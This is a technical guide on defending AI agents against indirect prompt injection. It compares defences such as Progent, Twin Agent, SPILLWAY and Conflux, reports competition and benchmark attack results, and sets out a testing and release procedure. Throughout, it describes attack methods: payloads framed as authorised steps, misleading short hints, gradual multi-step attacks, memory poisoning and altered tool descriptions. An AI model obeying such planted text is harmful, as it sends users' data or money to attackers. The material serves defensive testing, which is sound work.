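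Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), puts rules on tools instead. Before each call, code checks the tool's name and the details of the call against a list of what the task allows. One rule might permit email only to addresses in the firm's address book. Unlike CaMeL, Progent doesn't require the owner to rebuild the agent, because it can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools.

Progent doesn't record where details such as account numbers came from, so if a rule allows payments to any account, a number from a stranger's email passes as easily as one from the user. In its automated mode, a model writes the rules for each task and can revise them as tool results come in, so an attacker's text may reach the model that sets the limits. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test set, ASB.

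### Twin Agent

Strict separation fails at jobs where each step depends on the last. A coding agent, for example, can't plan a repair before it has read the bug report. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents and lets a little free text pass between them. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't execute anything, while the Safe Agent can act but never sees that text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and sends it a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters in most of the tests and 200 on AgentDojo. A detector checks each hint for injected instructions before the Safe Agent receives it.

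The design relies on the observation that hijacking recent models usually takes a long text. A useful hint, however, can be short because the Safe Agent already knows the rest of the situation.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs with planted instructions | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 97.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
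| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.5% | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| 60 tasks from DTap | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| 60 tasks from DTap | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 26.7% | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Without hints, the Safe Agent completed none of the software repairs because it didn't know what the bug was. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent repair more bugs but also helped attackers. On the repairs, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

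In the repair test, only the bug report was untrusted. The Safe Agent could read the project's files directly, so a payload in a README or an instruction file would reach it without passing through a hint. The length limit is also a weaker safeguard when the harmful part is short. A false account number or email address fits easily into 100 characters and needn't look like an instruction. Attacks succeeded on only 0.7% of AgentDojo's banking cases, but those attacks were fixed texts written without Twin Agent in mind, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

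### SPILLWAY

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, concentrate on where an action sends something. Mail software returns a sender's address in a field of its own, separate from the body of the message. A planted instruction usually has to go in free text, such as the body. SPILLWAY uses that difference:

1. Before the model reads a tool's output, fixed rules remove text that looks like an instruction to the agent and keep a copy of what they removed.
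2. When the model proposes an action, code looks up its destination. A destination passes if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for addresses, accounts or similar identities and it doesn't also appear in free text.
3. Code refuses any other destination unless a fixed rule for delegated tasks covers it. For some refused calls, a small local model may overrule the refusal if the user's request implies both the recipient and the action. It never gets to consider a destination that was in the removed text.

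This needs no plan for each task. Lim and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with three small or older models and averaged the results over four kinds of work:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

On one model, SPILLWAY added less than one model call and half a second per task, while Progent added between six and nine calls on two of the task types. The agent completed more tasks under attack with SPILLWAY than without it, because it no longer read the instructions that would have distracted it.

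The zero covers only attacks that send something to a destination the user never named. Lim and colleagues don't count false content sent to the right person, so their figures would leave out the attack that sends Bob the wrong price list. Some of the rules for removing text also match the marker that AgentDojo puts around its planted instructions, which a real attacker wouldn't use. This probably inflates the completion rates more than the security results, since the destination check alone let nothing through in a separate test on one model.

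The check relies on the sender field, which whoever emails the firm fills in, so a hijacked assistant could reply to the attacker with the invoices attached. Lim and colleagues tried 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, which is too little evidence to show whether SPILLWAY reliably stops such attacks. The firm would need a separate rule about what the assistant may send in a reply.

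### Conflux

Conflux uses permissions the organisation already has. An action may go ahead only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. If *X* is the set of those people and *P*(*u*) is the set of actions that person *u* may perform, the agent may perform only the actions in

⋂ *P*(*u*), taken over every *u* in *X*

Suppose the manager asks the agent to update a customer's record from a colleague's report. The software allows the update if both the manager and the colleague have permission to edit customer records. If an outsider wrote the report, the software blocks the update without having to decide whether the report contains an injection.

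Reading another person's text can only shrink this set of permitted actions, so the order of work matters. If only the bookkeeper may make payments and only the sales manager may change prices, an agent that first reads documents from both can do neither job. It can do both if each job runs in a separate session. The rule would severely restrict the small firm's assistant at first, because suppliers have no permissions in the firm's systems. After reading one supplier's email, the assistant couldn't take any action the rule covers until the firm had decided what suppliers may influence, such as the delivery date on their own orders.

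Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent, provided that the software checks every action and the records of influence are accurate. They report no completion rates, attack success rates or running costs from a working agent that takes actions. They did apply three versions of the rule to a set of invented delegation cases:

| Whose permission the action needs | Safe tasks allowed | Unsafe cases allowed |
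|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did write the data | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The system therefore needs good records to be usable, because without them it refuses 35 legitimate tasks. Laundering is a danger here too, as in an agent's memory. If an employee pastes an attacker's text into a new document and the software lists only the employee as author, the check misses the attacker. The proof also doesn't cover messages, or whether the amount and recipient of a permitted action are safe, so Conflux alone wouldn't have stopped the invoices from being sent out.

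### When the attacker knows the design

Developers had tested most of these systems only against attacks written beforehand. The detectors and trained models had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes security tools for agents, ran an adaptive test on Progent using part of AgentDojo. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted as the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. The attack presented the harmful action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to add it to the allowed list.

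| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The defence held, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. One of the three kinds of work provides no evidence about Progent, since no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The result also comes from only one hand-written attack and has not been independently reviewed.

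Stronger attacks have succeeded more often. Lim and colleagues replayed texts that another team's software had optimised against Progent, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The success rate was 12.4% on office-chat tasks, up from 7.6% with the standard attack, and 12.1% on travel tasks, up from 2.9%. Adaptive attackers exceeded 90% against many defences inside the model, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

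The failures in these tests came from different parts of the systems:

| System | What got through | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 2.6% to 12.4% of attacks in the tests above | Probably the rules, which a model wrote and could revise |
| Twin Agent | 11 of 232 adaptive attacks (4.7%) | The detector passed a bad hint and the Safe Agent acted on it |
| SPILLWAY without text removal | A payment to the attacker's account | The local model approved it |
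| RATION | 12.0% and 15.7% under two adaptive attacks | The system trusted tool descriptions that the attacker had altered |

Narisetty and colleagues don't say what caused Progent's remaining failures. Progent doesn't label data, so a wrong label can't be the cause. Most likely, either the original rules already allowed the harmful call or the model loosened those rules.

To test Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues tuned short hints to mislead the Safe Agent and planted an instruction telling the Explore Agent to copy them out. It did so every time. Bad hints passed the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded. The original successes therefore seem to be partly due to chance, but an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed.

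Du and colleagues built RATION, a monitor that limits an agent's total activity, and traced most of the successful attacks on it to a wrong assumption about trust. Both figures fell to 1.2% when they restored the original tool descriptions before each run. A wrong trust label, once found, is often easier to correct than a model's judgment.

Except for Progent's, the figures here come from each system's own developers. A strong attacker who has studied CaMeL, FIDES or SPILLWAY might find faults that these tests missed.

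### How much work the agent can still do

Du and colleagues also compared several of these systems on the same tasks. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, while those in the AgentDyn set require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
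| None | 86.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| CaMeL | 42.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Twin Agent | 51.4% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 0.3% |
| Progent | 80.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| RATION | 83.6% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 1.4% |

On the open-ended tasks, CaMeL, Twin Agent and Progent stopped nearly every attack but also prevented nearly all the legitimate work, so their low attack success rates mean little.

Du and colleagues built RATION, so they had more reason to tune it than its rivals. They reported a drop from 86.0% to 51.4% for Twin Agent on AgentDojo, which conflicts with Hu and colleagues' finding of no drop. The two teams used different models and may have set up Twin Agent differently. A firm can't tell from these papers which result to expect with its own agent.

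On DTap, which covers 14 kinds of work, none of the systems stopped attacks well. The attack success rate was 38.7% without a defence, 31.1% with Progent, 28.4% with CaMeL, 20.5% with Twin Agent and 16.5% with RATION. CaMeL's rate is surprisingly high for a system with strong guarantees. Altered tool descriptions may be part of the reason, since CaMeL's planner has to know what the tools do, and the guarantees assume that this information is accurate.

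On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION used 1.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, Twin Agent 1.7 times and Progent 2.6 times.

An agent protected against injection can still act unsafely without an attacker. In one small test with no attacker, a web page that the user had named was missing. The undefended agent often looked in places the user hadn't authorised, and did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs. With either Twin Agent or Progent, it did so in 58.3% of runs, and with RATION in none.

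### Choosing a design

The more of a task the owner can specify beforehand, the stricter the design can be.

| Kind of work | Suitable design | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions from a fixed set of responses | Action selector | The wrong response |
| Jobs with the same steps every time, such as sending out a schedule | A fixed plan | False content in the message |
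| Jobs where a recipient or file name comes from a document | CaMeL, data labels like those in FIDES, or a destination check like SPILLWAY's | False content sent to a permitted recipient |
| Repairing software or open-ended research | Twin Agent, Progent or RATION, inside a sandbox | Some attacks succeed |

For open-ended work, the rules on an agent's behaviour have to be looser, so the limits on what it can reach matter most. The firm's coding agent might use Twin Agent's hints to read bug reports and, as in CapScope, separate permissions for the agents that run tests and edit code. It shouldn't also send payments, which the firm can leave to a separate agent that follows a fixed plan and never reads the coding agent's notes.

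Some ordinary requests fit none of these designs well. If a user asks an agent to read a stranger's email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the stranger's text is supposed to cause the action. CaMeL would ask the user to approve it, which can lead to approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the field is determining which tasks like this can be made secure. The firm can reduce the harm by choosing a milder action, such as having the agent create a tentative entry that sends no invitations and that the user can delete.

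Conflux would suit an organisation that already keeps accurate permissions and authorship records, but it is too early to rely on it without results from a working agent.

### Who writes the rules, and how a bad one shows

Each of these systems needs someone to state what is allowed. A tool's developer knows which of its fields set a recipient, an account or a file, and should mark them. Lim and colleagues had to write such a list for each set of tasks they tested, and SPILLWAY would need another for any new set of tools. Staff who know the business should decide which recipients, amounts and kinds of data are acceptable. Willison is nervous about leaving this to ordinary users, because he still finds access policies hard to get right after two decades of work on application security.

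A model can draft the rules for a task, which saves a lot of effort. As in CapScope, it should write them before the agent reads anything untrusted, and it shouldn't be able to widen them later. If the task needs more access, a person can grant it.

People notice when a rule is too strict because legitimate calls fail. The agent may keep retrying, users receive more approval requests, and tasks go unfinished. A rule that is too loose causes none of these problems, so nobody complains about it. For example, if the firm permits email to any address at a large mail provider, a message to an attacker's account there appears in the log as an ordinary permitted call. Over time, complaints about strict rules will therefore tend to make the policy too loose. The firm should answer each complaint with the narrowest exception that solves the problem, such as allowing one supplier's address, and review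 the actions its rules have allowed as well as the ones they have blocked.

The effect of a missing label depends on the system's default. If unlabelled data counts as trusted, a forgotten label leaves an unnoticed security hole. Conflux blocks an action whenever any of the data behind it has an unknown author, so a forgotten label leads to a refused task, which someone will want to fix.

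## Testing an agent before and after release

Nobody complains about a rule that is too loose, so the small firm has to attack its own agent to find such rules. Suppose the firm is about to release a mail assistant that reads incoming messages, keeps notes on suppliers and sends replies. Software outside the model allows replies only to people in the firm's address book, and a broker holds the mail token. The firm needs to learn which harms these controls prevent, how often the remaining harms happen, and how much ordinary work the assistant still completes.

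### Running the test

1. Write down the harms that matter for this agent, each as a change that a tester can look for. "Leaks data" is too vague, but "a customer's invoice arrives in a mailbox outside the address book" is specific enough.
2. Copy the agent into a sandbox with the same model, tools, memory system and settings. Use dummy customers and test accounts, and put a unique made-up string in each dummy secret so that testers can search for it in every outgoing request.
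3. Run ordinary tasks without a payload. Then, as the user, ask the agent to perform each harmful action. If it fails because it can't work the tools, a failed attack will say nothing about its resistance.
4. Plant a payload for each harm in every source the agent reads, including attachments, error messages, tool descriptions and messages from other agents.
5. Run ordinary tasks that lead the agent to those sources, without warning it about attacks.
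6. Record whether the harm occurred, whether the agent completed the user's task, and whether its answer mentioned anything unusual.
7. Rewrite the payloads that failed, using what the agent did, and try again.

Six sources, five harms and ten ordinary tasks make 300 combinations, and five runs of each make 1,500. Software can do most of this work. The firm shouldn't skip sources to save time, because Fu and colleagues found that a payload that fails in a document may succeed in an error message.

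Testers need to record attack success and task completion separately because, as Du and colleagues point out, both can happen in the same run. In the supplier example, the manager received an accurate summary while the invoices went to the attacker.

Testers can check the address-book rule without fooling the model, by sending forbidden calls straight to the checking software, as a completely hijacked model might. The calls should put a stranger's address in every field that can hold one. If any call gets through, the software has a fault that improving the model won't fix.

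Some payloads take effect only in later sessions, so testing has to continue after the session in which the payload arrives. In their memory tests, Yang and colleagues carry account state over from one task to the next, and check that each sequence of tasks can run, since one task might delete an email that a later one needs. They search the agent's memory for an exact copy of the payload, a reworded version or a fragment. The firm should include tasks related to the payload, such as sending invoices, and run the tests both with an empty memory and with one containing several weeks of ordinary work.

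### What human attackers achieved

A firm's staff may miss attacks that experienced people would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and the control of graphical interfaces.

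In each scenario, the participant wrote text to be inserted at one place in an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent perform the harmful action and give a final answer with no sign of it. In one, a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary of urgent mail. A tester who checked only for outgoing data would have missed that harm.

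Participants succeeded 8,648 times and defeated every model at least once. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Success rates from two tests are therefore directly comparable only if both tests count attempts the same way.

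The participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone emailing the firm would rarely know that much. But each attack had to succeed within one turn of the agent's work, so the competition didn't cover gradual attacks or later sessions. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

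The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way around. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models, so a firm that uses a closed model would learn little from testing with them. The organisers offer to run their full collection on request.

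Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on production agents, the software that companies release. The bounty should reveal faults that tests with simulated tools can't.

An earlier and larger Gray Swan competition ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. The 44 scenarios imitated deployed agents with simulated tools. Participants tried to make the agents break their stated policies and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8%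 and 4.2%.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attempt per scenario caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the rates apply to an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks, not to one starting from nothing.

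The lower rates in the later competition don't show that agents have become safer, because that competition used different models and scenarios, counted attempts differently and usually required the attacker to leave no trace in the answer.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Competitions are expensive, so researchers also use automated benchmarks that they can rerun after every change. Two from 2026, AgentDyn and AgentLAB, build on a framework that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). AgentDojo simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of ordinary user tasks, a set of attacker's goals, and marked places for planted text. The first version paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

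40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

A later version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code compares the environment with its earlier state to check, for example, whether money moved or an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

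AgentDojo lets researchers add attacks suited to each defence, but later studies often reuse its standard attack text, which tells the agent to do another task first. Its tasks are also short. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan.

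AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which make 560 cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They also include useful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to enter a code it has just emailed. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text will fail these tasks.

Li and colleagues say that every task in AgentDyn needs planning along the way. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, sorts the same tasks by how much the user's request leaves open: 12 leave the action open, 30 leave only some details open and 18 specify everything. Both descriptions can be right, because even a fully specified purchase may involve an unexpected code. But AgentDyn contains fewer really open-ended requests than its name suggests.

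AgentDyn is a better test of whether a defence permits useful work than of whether it stops a determined attacker. Its standard attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 5.0% of cases, and an attack the researchers adapted by hand succeeded in 5.6%. They told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't measure how well approvals work.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more time. Its 644 cases in 28 environments cover five kinds of attack, and the attacker revises its text in response to what the agent does. In two kinds, the attacker is the agent's own user. In the other three, the attacker plants text that gives the agent an extra task, gradually changes its objective or poisons its memory. To add a task, the attacker may first get the agent to search its mailbox, so that sending an email seems like a natural next step.

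Spreading the extra task over several steps raised the attack's success rate against GPT-5.1 from 2.1% to 21.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both the original and the spread-out version every time, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. A test that planted only extra tasks would have missed that weakness.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whole tasks, with code to check the result | Later sessions, most tasks that need a change of plan, and attacks beyond the standard ones unless the tester adds them |
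| AgentDyn | Longer tasks and useful outside instructions | Strong attacks, later sessions, human approval |
| AgentLAB | Gradual attacks and poisoned memory | Real accounts and tools |
| 2026 competition | Skilled people and hidden harm | Gradual attacks and later sessions |

None of these tests includes the firm's own mailbox rules, address book or suppliers. They can help the firm choose a model and give it ideas for payloads, but it still has to test its own assistant.

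### Repeated attempts

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests on an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, and the strongest standard attack in AgentDojo succeeded only 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the testers hadn't designed them for.

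CAISI also measured five attacks separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the individual rates differed widely. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the computer. It sent out large amounts of data less often, but doing so would cause severe damage. The firm should therefore set a separate limit for each attack instead of relying on an average.

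When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

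If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1% success rate who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's 57% would likewise have risen to almost 100% after 25 attempts, but it reached only 80% because the attempts weren't independent. Repeating an attack helps when the agent sometimes falls for it, but does little when the agent almost never performs the action the attacker wants.

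If one payload in ten works 10% of the time and the others never work, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one payload and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. If the first 50 attempts each have a 1% chance of success and help the attacker find a payload that works 10% of the time, 50 more attempts with that payload bring the total chance of at least one success to 99.7%. Defenders also learn, and may block a sender after the first few emails. A payload that works on one firm's agent may also work on other firms' agents that use the same model, so those agents can fail at the same time.

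A test without any successful attacks leaves some uncertainty as well. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a success, the bound is 2.95%. At that rate, the next 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The firm needs 299 trials without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. If one attack succeeds, the firm needs 473 trials in total for the 1% bound.

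These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Running one payload 299 times shows how the agent responds to that payload, but gives almost no evidence about a differently worded one. The trials should use many payloads, tasks and sources. Even then, the bound doesn't cover an attack method that nobody has tried.

### False assurances

Several kinds of result can make an agent look safer than it is:

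- It resists published attack texts. Li and colleagues think that developers have probably trained many newer models on the common ones, so the model may only have learned to recognise them.
- It refuses or raises an alarm after acting. Manus displayed its warning only after the stranger's code had run. Testers should look at the accounts and files to see what happened, whatever the agent says.
- It can't carry out the attacker's task. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often bungled the harmful action. Replacing a weak model with a better one may therefore expose the firm to attacks that used to fail.
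- It works well when nobody attacks it. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o with the detector PromptGuard 2 completed 60.0% of tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, because the detector discarded all of a tool's output when it found an injection. Without the detector, the agent completed 55.5% under attack. An attacker could use such a detector to stop the firm's work without stealing anything.

Testers can also make an agent look less safe than it is by counting blocked calls as successful attacks. A harmful call may appear in the transcript even when software blocked it, so Lim and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changed something in the environment. The firm should still record blocked calls, since they show how often attacks led the model to attempt something harmful.

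### The release decision

The firm should decide what it will accept before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to adjust the limits to fit them. It might use these for the mail assistant:

| Harm | Limit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices or other private data reach someone outside the address book | Must be impossible | The software refuses every forbidden call the testers send it, and the display program loads nothing from outside |
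| One customer's invoice reaches another customer or a supplier | Must be impossible | The software matches the invoice to the recipient in the firm's records |
| The assistant makes a payment, changes bank details or runs a program | Must be impossible | It has no tool or credential that permits this |
| A stored note widens the assistant's permissions | Must be impossible | False notes placed in memory don't change what the software allows |
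| A summary contains an attacker's false statement | Below 1% of attacks | No successes in 299 varied trials, or one in 473 |
| The assistant fails an ordinary task | At most 5% more often than without the controls | The same tasks, with and without the controls |

The second row is needed because the address-book rule alone would let a hijacked assistant send one customer's invoice to another. "Impossible" here means that code outside the model prevents the harm even if the model is completely hijacked. If one of these harms occurs even once, the firm should postpone the release and correct the code or remove the access, however low the average rate is. If the model only tends to avoid a harm, running more trials doesn't make that harm impossible.

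The 1% limit for false summaries depends on how staff use the summaries. If the firm receives 20 malicious emails a month, a 1% success rate would produce about 2.4 false summaries a year. That may be acceptable for delivery dates that staff confirm before acting on them, but not if someone pays invoices from the summary without looking at the original. The firm would have to change that practice before releasing the assistant.

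If the assistant exceeds this limit, the firm can restrict what it summarises, show the original text beside each important detail, or keep the old process. It could also release the assistant to two or three staff members first, with a person checking every reply. That limits the damage while the firm learns which tasks its tests left out.

### Logs and new tests

After release, the firm needs enough information to reconstruct an attack that nobody noticed at the time. It should log:

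- everything that entered the context, with its source;
- each call the model proposed, the software's decision, and what actually happened;
- the full address of every outgoing request, including requests from the program that displays the answers;
- each memory entry the assistant wrote, changed or retrieved;
- what a person saw and approved;
- the versions of the model, tools, skills, memory system and rules in use.

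The assistant must not be able to change these logs. Because they contain customers' data, few people should have access to them, and the software should remove credentials before saving anything. The firm should keep each record for at least as long as any memory entry that came from it. If it deletes mail records after 30 days, it can't trace a false note that takes effect in the third month.

Logs also show what normal work looks like, so the firm can use them to set limits, as Du and colleagues did, for example on how many messages the assistant sends per task. The firm can also add a dummy customer whose invoices nobody has a reason to open. If the assistant retrieves one, someone should investigate, even if every call was within the rules.

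Some changes make part of the earlier evidence obsolete:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A different or updated model | All the attacks on the model, including newly written ones, and ordinary tasks |
| A new tool or data source | The paths through it, its permissions, and payloads in its description, output and error messages |
| A new or edited skill or instruction file | Tasks that load it, and any scripts it contains |
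| A different memory system or new memory settings | Writing, retrieval and later use, starting with a copy of the existing memory |
| A new permission rule or exception | Forbidden calls sent straight to the software |

CAISI's results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that repeating only the old attacks after a model update isn't enough. The firm should pin the model version where the vendor allows it, and run the tests before switching to a new one. If the vendor can update the model without notice, the firm can run a small set of attacks and ordinary tasks every night and repeat the full test when the results change.
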